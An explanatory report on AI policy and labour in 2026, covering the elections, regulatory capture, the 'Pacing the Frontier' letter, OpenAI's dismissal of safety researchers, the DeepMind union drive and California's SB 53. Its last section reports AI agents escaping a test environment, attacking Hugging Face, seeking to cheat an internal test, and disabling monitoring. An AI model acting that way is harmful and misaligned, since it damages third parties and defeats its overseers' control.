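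The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Siena and Ipsos polls fit Hashim's view better, but AI may have added to anger about jobs, bills and corruption in ways that asking voters for their top issue would not show.

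### Is a strong federal law now likely?

Hashim nevertheless argues that the results made strong AI legislation much more likely. A voter who chose a Democrat because of grocery prices still helped elect a Congress that is keener on regulating AI. Members also have less reason to fear industry money now that it has failed. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

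Passing laws would be harder if the president objected. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would have to persuade four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives. In September Trump described worries about AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy". Hashim suggests that losing so badly might change the president's mind, which is possible but can't be relied on.

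The Democrats may also disagree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the winners came from across the party and have little consensus on AI. It is much easier for them to campaign together against data centres than to agree on who should license a frontier model.

Politicians moved quickly after the vote. By November 20, Representative Lori Trahan had released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that set a federal minimum standard and added automated AI research to its list of catastrophic risks. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that California had by then announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. The election probably encouraged both, but METR had also just published its alarming estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

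### How does the industry influence policy between elections?

Elections are only the most visible part of this. *Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains so much influence over its own rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. Kevin Wei and colleagues studied the risk in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which they interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts were mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation or to rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

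- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss (15 of the 17 interviews)
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13)
- academic capture, for example by funding researchers (10)
- information management, or controlling what officials and the public find out (9)
- cultural capture through status, where officials defer to prestigious companies (7)
- media capture (7)

The numbers show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how often it works or how much it changes. Seventeen people is a small sample, and experts who study capture may be prone to seeing it. The ranking is still useful because it puts agenda-setting above conventional lobbying, which is easier to trace. A researcher can compare two drafts of SB 53 and see that an audit requirement disappeared, but it is much harder to notice a requirement that nobody proposed because companies had already persuaded everyone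 it was unrealistic.

Information management is a problem in AI even if companies behave well, because they know far more about their models than any regulator does. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, more transparency and better access for civil-society groups.

In the 2026 election, Anthropic helped to fund the side that wanted more rules, whereas people usually think of capture as an industry seeking fewer. Leading the Future's supporters believe that regulation protects established companies from new competitors. If they are right, Anthropic's support for safety laws could also be a form of capture. This is a serious argument, but it applies to some rules much more than others. A licence that takes years to obtain would keep out small companies, but the three state laws on frontier AI mostly spare small developers,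 so they do much less to protect Anthropic from start-ups.

### Should safety advocates build a mass movement?

For most of its history, the AI safety community preferred to work through experts. Transformer credits this approach with some successes, including the British AI Safety Institute and Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. Supporters of a mass movement conclude that experts can win an argument and still lose the policy as soon as industry money or a new president arrives, and that only large numbers of voters can make politicians fear the public more than the industry. Some add that moderate proposals do not prevent industry opposition, since companies fought even SB 1047, which its supporters considered modest.

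Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, a 2025 essay, argues that this would do more harm than good. The argument has several parts:

1. Useful safety policies change as the technology changes. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, for example, would now have an obsolete demand, and movements find it hard to change demands without splitting.
2. Success is invisible. Road safety campaigners could switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can count a fall in the risk of extinction.
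3. Most people who dislike AI are worried about jobs, the environment or the power of big companies. They would soon outnumber the people who care about loss of control, and the movement would pursue their aims instead.
4. Politicians treat public anger as a sign of what millions of other voters think. If funders have paid to organise it, 5,000 angry callers are evidence only of the funders' budget.
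5. Opponents would blame respectable organisations for anything embarrassing that protesters did, especially if they shared donors.

Leicht's main example is the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht argues that senators believed the opposition to the moratorium was genuine because it came through figures such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who were clearly not safety researchers. If safety groups had spent the previous year organising populist conservatives, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the opposition as fake. This is plausible, but one vote can't establish it. Senators also tend to abandon a proposal once it is clearly going to lose, so the 99 votes probably exaggerate how many senators were moved by public feeling.

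Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international halt, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with all sorts of worries as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. That condition would help prevent capture, though it would also keep the movement smaller. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects. Rogers argues that the climate movement holds together despite many disagreements because nearly everyone in it wants to limit warming, but was less sure that people worried about copyright, jobs and extinction could find a similar common goal.

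Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined pressure on lawmakers with growing popular support against a powerful economic interest. But that campaign took two decades to win its first major law, and many AI safety advocates think they have less time than that.

Protesters have already caused the kind of embarrassment that Leicht predicted. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by an activist. PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, both condemned violence. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but Leicht doubts that it could do so with AI groups that share funders.

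The 2026 election proved supporters of a movement right that the public could become a serious political force, and much sooner than most insiders expected. They were less right that safety groups would always have less money than their opponents, since the groups outspent them. Leicht's warning about capture also seems right. The public anger that appeared was mostly about data centres, electricity bills and favours for billionaires, and nobody in the safety community had to organise it. A ban on local data centres might slow AI by limiting computing power, or might just move the buildings elsewhere, but it would not require anyone to test a model.

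Leicht would prefer many narrow groups, each representing people with a particular stake in AI, and names Encode as the model. Encode's sponsorship of SB 53 is a better documented success than anything the protest groups have achieved. Supporters of a mass movement can answer that SB 53 is a weak law, and that Encode and its allies had no such movement behind them when legislators removed its audit requirement.

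## What can AI company employees win by acting together?

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. This is still AI workers' most famous victory, but little of it has lasted. Palantir took over the work, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Google quietly removed the promise from its website in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but it went ahead.

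The Maven protesters changed Google's behaviour for several years, while the Pentagon simply found another supplier.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter, which The Spokesman-Review covered. They wanted companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, provide anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not punish people who went public when those channels failed. *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, called the focus on paperwork disappointing because the signatories could have warned about AI's dangers instead. But the contracts mattered because they discouraged staff from giving such warnings. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise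 not to criticise the company.

### Why would a company listen to its staff?

A frontier developer depends on a few researchers who are hard to replace. Curi reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Employees also see how a model behaves long before anyone writes its system card, and a company can't easily claim that its own chief scientist doesn't understand the technology. *Activism by the AI Community* surveyed six years of campaigns up to 2020 and attributed their success to a shared culture and high demand for scarce talent.

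Most tech workers are not so scarce. Google employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview with JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, makes the same point about the whole industry and puts much of the blame on AI. Lovely thinks even the top researchers are near the peak of their power, because they are trying to build systems that can do AI research without them. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

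If Lovely is right, researchers will lose their leverage just as AI begins to improve itself, which is the moment many of them fear most.

Money also discourages dissent. Companies pay staff partly in shares that *vest*, meaning that employees receive them in instalments and lose the rest if they leave. In *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor doubted that a large fraction of staff would ever give up unvested shares for a cause.

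Acting together reduces each employee's risk of being dismissed for criticising the company. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and would face a 50% chance of dismissal for speaking out alone. The expected loss is $1 million. If 400 people sign the same letter and the company would dismiss up to three of them at random, each signatory's chance of dismissal is at most 0.75% and the expected loss is at most $15,000. These numbers are invented, and a real company would be more likely to pick the organisers, so they need more courage than the 400th person to sign. Companies have also dismissed larger groups. According to Lovely, Google fired 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

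Acting together does less to free employees from confidentiality obligations. Four hundred employees can say together that they are worried, but if they publish the test results that worry them, all 400 may have broken their contracts.

### What did "Pacing the Frontier" ask for?

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

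The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, they wrote, but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The payoff table for two racing companies shows the same problem, which is why the signatories took their request to a government instead of asking their own employers to stop. They wanted the option to slow down to exist in case the world needed it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

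The request is more useful to an official than the 2023 statement on extinction risk, because it identifies who should act and what they should work on. An official could, for example, fund research into verifying how much computing power a rival country is using. But the signatories did not propose a budget, a deadline or any particular tool, so a government could also respond with only a small workshop.

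Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement played down the danger. He objected especially to its mild opening, which says only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the opening was weak but defended the statement as close to the strongest text that so many important people would sign. This is probably true, but it also limits what we can conclude from the signatures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree with each other. Among those at OpenAI, for example, Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping".

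### Who signed it?

A copy of the public list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, and all other companies 18. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent.

Many of the signatories were very senior, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Recruiters and salespeople also signed.

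Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures that evening with the number of people on LinkedIn who gave each company as their employer.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |

The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories worked in other parts of the company.

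OpenAI's total later reached 394, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom the company had just dismissed. That is about 3.8% of the 10,473 employees listed on LinkedIn. LinkedIn only roughly indicates the size of a workforce, but even if OpenAI had only 8,000 employees, the share would be just under 5%.

The signatories were a small minority of the staff, but the other 96% didn't necessarily disagree. Some may never have seen the statement, and others may have feared for their jobs. The share who signed was presumably much higher among the researchers who train and test models, whom OpenAI most needs to keep.

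### Did the companies and the government respond?

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Anthropic noted that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. The company said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

These endorsements strengthen the statement as a sign of agreement, but they also make it a weaker example of workers' power. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. Employees take little risk by signing a text that management helped write and that asks nothing of management. The companies also had a commercial reason to agree, since a slowdown that applied to everyone would not put them behind their competitors.

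Altman said the company had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The federal government's most visible response to the summer's events was the voluntary accord of September 2026. It covers controls and audits inside each company but contains no way to slow all of them at once. That month, President Trump rejected global controls on AI at the United Nations, which came close to refusing the international part of the request. State legislators can't negotiate with China, but they have been more sympathetic. The lead sponsors of the three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to work together on pacing.

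### How did staff stop a $25 million donation?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised the group. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that the company's politics were already being discussed internally by June 1, 2026, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post on the subject for employees. In August, Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that employees' political donations had diverged from their leaders' and lined up with those of OpenAI's main competitor.

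At the end of September Brockman told staff there were no plans for a second donation and called the affair "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

This case is probably the best evidence from 2026 that employees can change an executive's mind. The objections came before the decision, Brockman announced it to the people who had objected, and Lovely's account rests on internal messages from the time. There were other reasons to back out, though. AI companies were unpopular, OpenAI was under scrutiny over Hugging Face, and an election was five weeks away.

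The practical effect was small. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and still had most of its launch money in mid-October, so it was not short of funds for the election. Cancelling the gift also gave OpenAI's rivals no advantage. A demand to delay a profitable model by three months would be a much harder test of employees' power, because the company would lose customers to competitors.

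Employees also claim some credit for OpenAI's recent support for state laws. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate but its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company. The complaint is useful evidence because the source was unsympathetic to the researchers, but it could also be a convenient way to blame them for a policy that executives had chosen for their own reasons. A White House official also described OpenAI to Curi much more warmly.

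### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On October 1, 2026, a day or so after the news about Brockman, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) linked the dismissals to work with an outside evaluation organisation, and noted that all three had often posted about AI safety in the weeks before.

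The researchers replied about a week later in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They gave a separate explanation for each person:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The company was still writing its policies for such work as it went along, and Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve *monitorability*, meaning people's ability to spot bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported the work.
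- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruitment. When this was no longer necessary, Wang asked the IT department to remove the access, but it failed to do so. Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied being the source of a news story about a new model design that would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI rejected the researchers' account in a statement on October 9, saying they had "violated clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not explain what each person had done. Korbak said OpenAI had cited the manner of the communication with METR as the reason but had given no further details. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate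 interests.

Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence, and both sides could be partly right. A researcher could break a real rule while doing useful safety work, and a company could enforce that rule more eagerly against people it found troublesome. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the policies were clear. OpenAI could have helped outsiders decide whom to believe by publishing the policies that applied to outside evaluators that summer, without revealing any secrets about its models.

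The researchers were mostly worried about their former colleagues. They wrote that if behaviour that was normal in September was a reason for dismissal in October, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. They asked the company to keep its promise to let evaluators work inside it, not to make its models any harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

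OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors in November, although the researchers had feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop the idea. But Altman had promised such assessors before the dismissals, so the agreements can't be credited to the researchers' letter. The terms that limit Apollo Research's conversations with staff are clearer than the rules the researchers described, but they probably allow less openness than the culture the researchers wanted to preserve.

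### Would SB 53 have protected them?

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at frontier developers since January 2026. A company may not use a contract to prevent them from making certain disclosures, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

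SB 53's main improvement is that it covers reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. California already protected employees who told the authorities about suspected violations of the law. But releasing a dangerous model may be legal, so a worried researcher might have had no violation to report. Under SB 53, the researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

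Its protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovered something alarming while making a model faster might not qualify. To be protected, the employee must also take the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists, other AI companies or outside evaluators.

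The three OpenAI researchers probably met the first condition, since safety was their job. But OpenAI's complaint seems to have been mostly about communication with outsiders, and the act would not protect a conversation with METR even if METR was the organisation best able to understand the problem. The researchers also did not present themselves as whistleblowers. They said they were doing the work OpenAI had assigned them.

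A simple amendment could add accredited evaluators to the list of permitted recipients. Companies would reasonably object that this would expose their secrets to more people, so legislators would have to require the evaluators to keep those secrets confidential. Illinois will have to decide who counts as a qualified auditor for its own law, and California could use the same definition.

### What does American labour law protect?

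The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. For example, it protects two engineers who jointly complain about their hours. It excludes supervisors and managers, and therefore many of the most senior people who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

The act protects people as workers, so a demand about public safety fits it badly. Three decisions give an idea of where the line falls:

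- In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a dispute over their contract, but the leaflets did not mention it.
- In 1978 the court ruled that workers may campaign on political questions that affect them as employees, such as the minimum wage. It added that the connection to their jobs could become too remote.
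- In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that applies the act, refused to protect nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board held that they were acting for the patients and not for themselves.

The nurses' case is discouraging for AI researchers. By its reasoning, a group that publicly urged a company not to release a model because it could help terrorists would be acting for the public. The group would have a much stronger case if it complained that 80-hour weeks were making its members careless with safety tests, or asked for protection against retaliation. Employees who want to slow down a release may therefore be safer complaining about their working conditions than about the harm the model might do.

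Sharing confidential information with outsiders would be riskier still, because the act gives no general right to disclose an employer's technical secrets.

A recognised union could make a company bargain over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. Courts generally leave basic business decisions to management, probably including whether to release a model. But a union could negotiate a clause that lets staff refuse certain projects. It could also win a rule, common in American union contracts, that the employer may dismiss people only for "just cause" and must prove its case to an independent arbitrator. If Korbak, Wang and Balesni had been covered by such a contract, somebody outside OpenAI would have examined the evidence against them.

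Employees can't count on the Board to side with them. President Trump dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025, well before her term ended, as *The Uncertain Future of the NLRB* recounts. The Board then had too few members to decide cases, but it has since regained its quorum under Republican control and may reconsider decisions that favoured workers. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* describes how student workers at Stanford gave up their attempt to unionise amid fears that the Board would use such a case to remove bargaining rights from students at other private universities. AI researchers who want a new precedent on public safety should probably consider whether this Board would set one in their favour.

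### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt to organise a frontier developer is in Britain. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind voted to seek recognition, with 98% in favour, according to the union. Only existing members voted, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff want. Google stressed this at the time, saying there had been "no vote to unionize".

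The members want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries, restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and give individual employees the right to refuse work on moral grounds. They have considered holding "research strikes" if Google refuses. Staff would quietly avoid work that significantly improved products such as Gemini, while still making minor updates. This could slow the company down without giving it an obvious person to discipline, but it might be illegal, since industrial action in Britain normally needs a formal ballot to be protected.

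Talks with Google went badly. John Chadfield, a national officer of the Communication Workers Union, accused managers of delegating the talks to human resources as a "box-ticking exercise". On November 12 his union and the union Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of eligible staff at roughly 1,000. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith throughout.

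Separately, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

DeepMind staff had not yet voted on union representation by December 1, when Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two supporters for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Steinhorn puts the number of staff at 1,200 and explains that the unions will win if more people vote yes than no. The organisers hope for a turnout above 50%. If exactly half of the staff voted, 301 yes votes would be enough to win the unions the right to negotiate for all 1,200.

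Winning union recognition would not oblige Google to discuss most of the demands. Under Britain's statutory procedure, an employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but over other subjects only if both sides agree to include them. Of the four demands, the right to refuse work seems the most achievable, because it concerns an employee's own duties. Google could still give the project to somebody else, but several refusals could delay it if few people had the necessary skills.

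A union could still keep up pressure for the other demands. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct and came from making controversial projects too costly to continue. A union that can lawfully strike over pay can impose costs, and managers would know what else its members were angry about.

### Which method works best?

| Method | People needed | Main risk to them | Recent case | Result |
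|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal criticism | A few dozen respected staff, perhaps | Damage to their careers | Brockman's donation, 2026 | Brockman cancelled it |
| Open letter | Hundreds, to attract attention | Small if the company approves | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Endorsements by two companies |
| Public resignation | One | Loss of job, access and unvested shares | Jacob Coxon at Anthropic, 2026 | Colleagues backed Coxon's concerns |
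| Whistleblowing | One | Retaliation | Reports under SB 53 | Confidential, with anonymised totals from 2027 |
| Union | A majority of those who vote | Months of conflict with management | Google DeepMind in Britain, 2026 | No ballot yet |

A public resignation is hard to ignore, but an employee can do it only once. Participants in the LessWrong discussion point out that people who resign also give up their bargaining power. Jacob Coxon, who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly criticised its safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed the criticism while keeping their jobs, which partly avoided this problem because Anthropic then had to deal with critics who still worked there. Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access that same month. The dispute may have contributed to that decision, though the summer's hacking incidents had given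 the company plenty of other reasons.

Whistleblowing is the best choice for an employee with a specific secret that a regulator could act on. It is not much use to an employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, since this is already widely known.

Letters are quick and easy to organise, and people at competing companies can sign the same one. This is valuable because a union that slows down one developer may just help its rivals. The Maven protesters had this problem when Palantir took the contract. But employers have learned that they can ignore letters. Lovely reports that earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 people at Google and over 100 at OpenAI signed one against the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and that both companies signed Pentagon deals.

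Lovely expects employees to have a lot of influence over contracts like these, but doubts that they can stop a company from pursuing its main goal of automating AI research. The record so far fits this view, which if anything slightly overstates employees' influence. Employees have cancelled a donation, delayed some military work and pushed a company towards supporting bills that it might have supported anyway. None of these cases involved a frontier developer giving up a model it wanted to release.

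The evidence is also biased towards success. Journalists write about campaigns that win or cause a scandal, and hardly anyone hears about a petition that few people signed. A fair estimate of the success rate would need a list of all the attempts.

### Do employees care more about safety than their bosses?

Plans to make AI safer through workers' power assume that workers want more safety than management does. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* replied that this is not obvious. In *Unions for AI safety?*, on the same site, another contributor pointed out that workers often organise to make their own jobs safer, but much less often over harms to other people, such as pollution.

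In May 2026, Meta employees began a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI models. By mid-June over 1,600 had signed, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). About six weeks later, 62 Meta employees were on the first day's list for "Pacing the Frontier". The comparison is a bit unfair, because the May petition had weeks to collect names and concerned everybody at Meta, but a gap of more than 25 to one is hard to explain by timing alone.

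OpenAI's employees have also used their collective power against a board that was supposed to put safety first. When the directors of its controlling non-profit removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. That was over 90% of the staff, compared with 3.8% for the 2026 statement. Altman was back within days. Many employees doubtless thought the board had behaved badly, since it barely explained itself, but they also had shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

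Employees' shares are a general problem for this strategy. An employee with $2 million in OpenAI stock benefits from a successful launch just as an investor does, and a union of such employees might well vote to release a model sooner.

There is some evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's staff donated to the political side that wanted stricter rules, while their president funded its opponents. The DeepMind organisers are risking their careers over wars they are not fighting in, so at least some workers will organise on behalf of other people. But their main cause is military use, and a member who cares deeply about Gaza may have no opinion on whether Gemini could escape its developers' control.

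Employees who do worry about this may also be unevenly spread across companies. If safety-minded people leave for the company they trust most, as a contributor to *Unions for AI safety?* suggested, those who stay behind have fewer allies. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" fit this pattern, with nearly 10% of staff signing at Anthropic and about 2% at Google DeepMind. The same contributor warned that companies might stop hiring people with a reputation for slowing things down, which would worsen the imbalance.

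A letter can succeed with a committed minority, but a union has to follow its majority, so employees who are mainly worried about catastrophe would do better to ask a union for things their colleagues also want. For example, nearly everyone at an AI company would like protection from arbitrary dismissal, including those who think the risks are exaggerated, and that protection would help the few who need to report that something has gone wrong.

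## What happened when the rules met a serious incident in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face. California's SB 53 had been in force for a little over six months, but state officials said the attack fell below the law's threshold for reporting. Four months later, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under two much older laws that do not mention AI.

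| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the attack |
| Early August | OpenAI staff give more details at a security conference in Las Vegas |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September 9 | Governor Newsom signs two laws on AI auditors |
| September 14 | Fortune reports a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI has breached SB 53 |
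| Early October | OpenAI reports that agents it used internally were able to disable monitoring |
| Late October | California lawmakers question AI executives at a hearing |
| November 16 | Bonta sues OpenAI |
| December 7 | California legislators introduce AB 1, SB 27 and other AI bills |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hundreds of agents took part and coordinated their actions, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. They ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. They seem to have been looking for information to help them cheat on one of the company's internal tests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

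OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Such delays make reporting rules hard to design. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report late without breaking the law.

### Why did SB 53 not cover it?

The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

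- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." OpenAI certainly lost control, but there is no public evidence that anyone was hurt.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. This would require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.
- Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury.
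- A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the last kind leaves much room for argument. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company do seem to demonstrate an increased risk. But an official would also have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, and showing that OpenAI failed to notice what they were doing would not be enough. Even the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wants to change the law, describes it as "unclear" whether any incident of the past year met the threshold.

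SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the attack. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own, rather than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill did not require that anyone be injured first. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the texts of the bills support him on this point.

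The public would not have learned much from a report under SB 53, though, because the state keeps such reports confidential. The threshold therefore mainly affects what officials learn and how early.

### How did the facts come out?

Most of the early information came from OpenAI. After the July 21 disclosure, its staff told the security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, without human involvement. Less than a month after the disclosure, the company said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security.

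*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes an early October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. In November, OpenAI published research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. OpenAI supplied this access free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. METR may have had no better tool for reviewing so much material. But an investigator who relies on the company it is investigating for tools, budget and records is in a weak position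 if that company becomes less cooperative. The sum also suggests what a public authority would have to spend. It is 40% of the largest fine that SB 53 allows for a violation.

After the attorney general demanded information, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The complaint does not explain how serious these cases were, and some may have been trivial. It also lists several other attacks that OpenAI or outsiders have identified since July. The alleged targets include code databases that many applications depend on, websites that the public uses for information, and foreign government databases with sensitive health records. In another case, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

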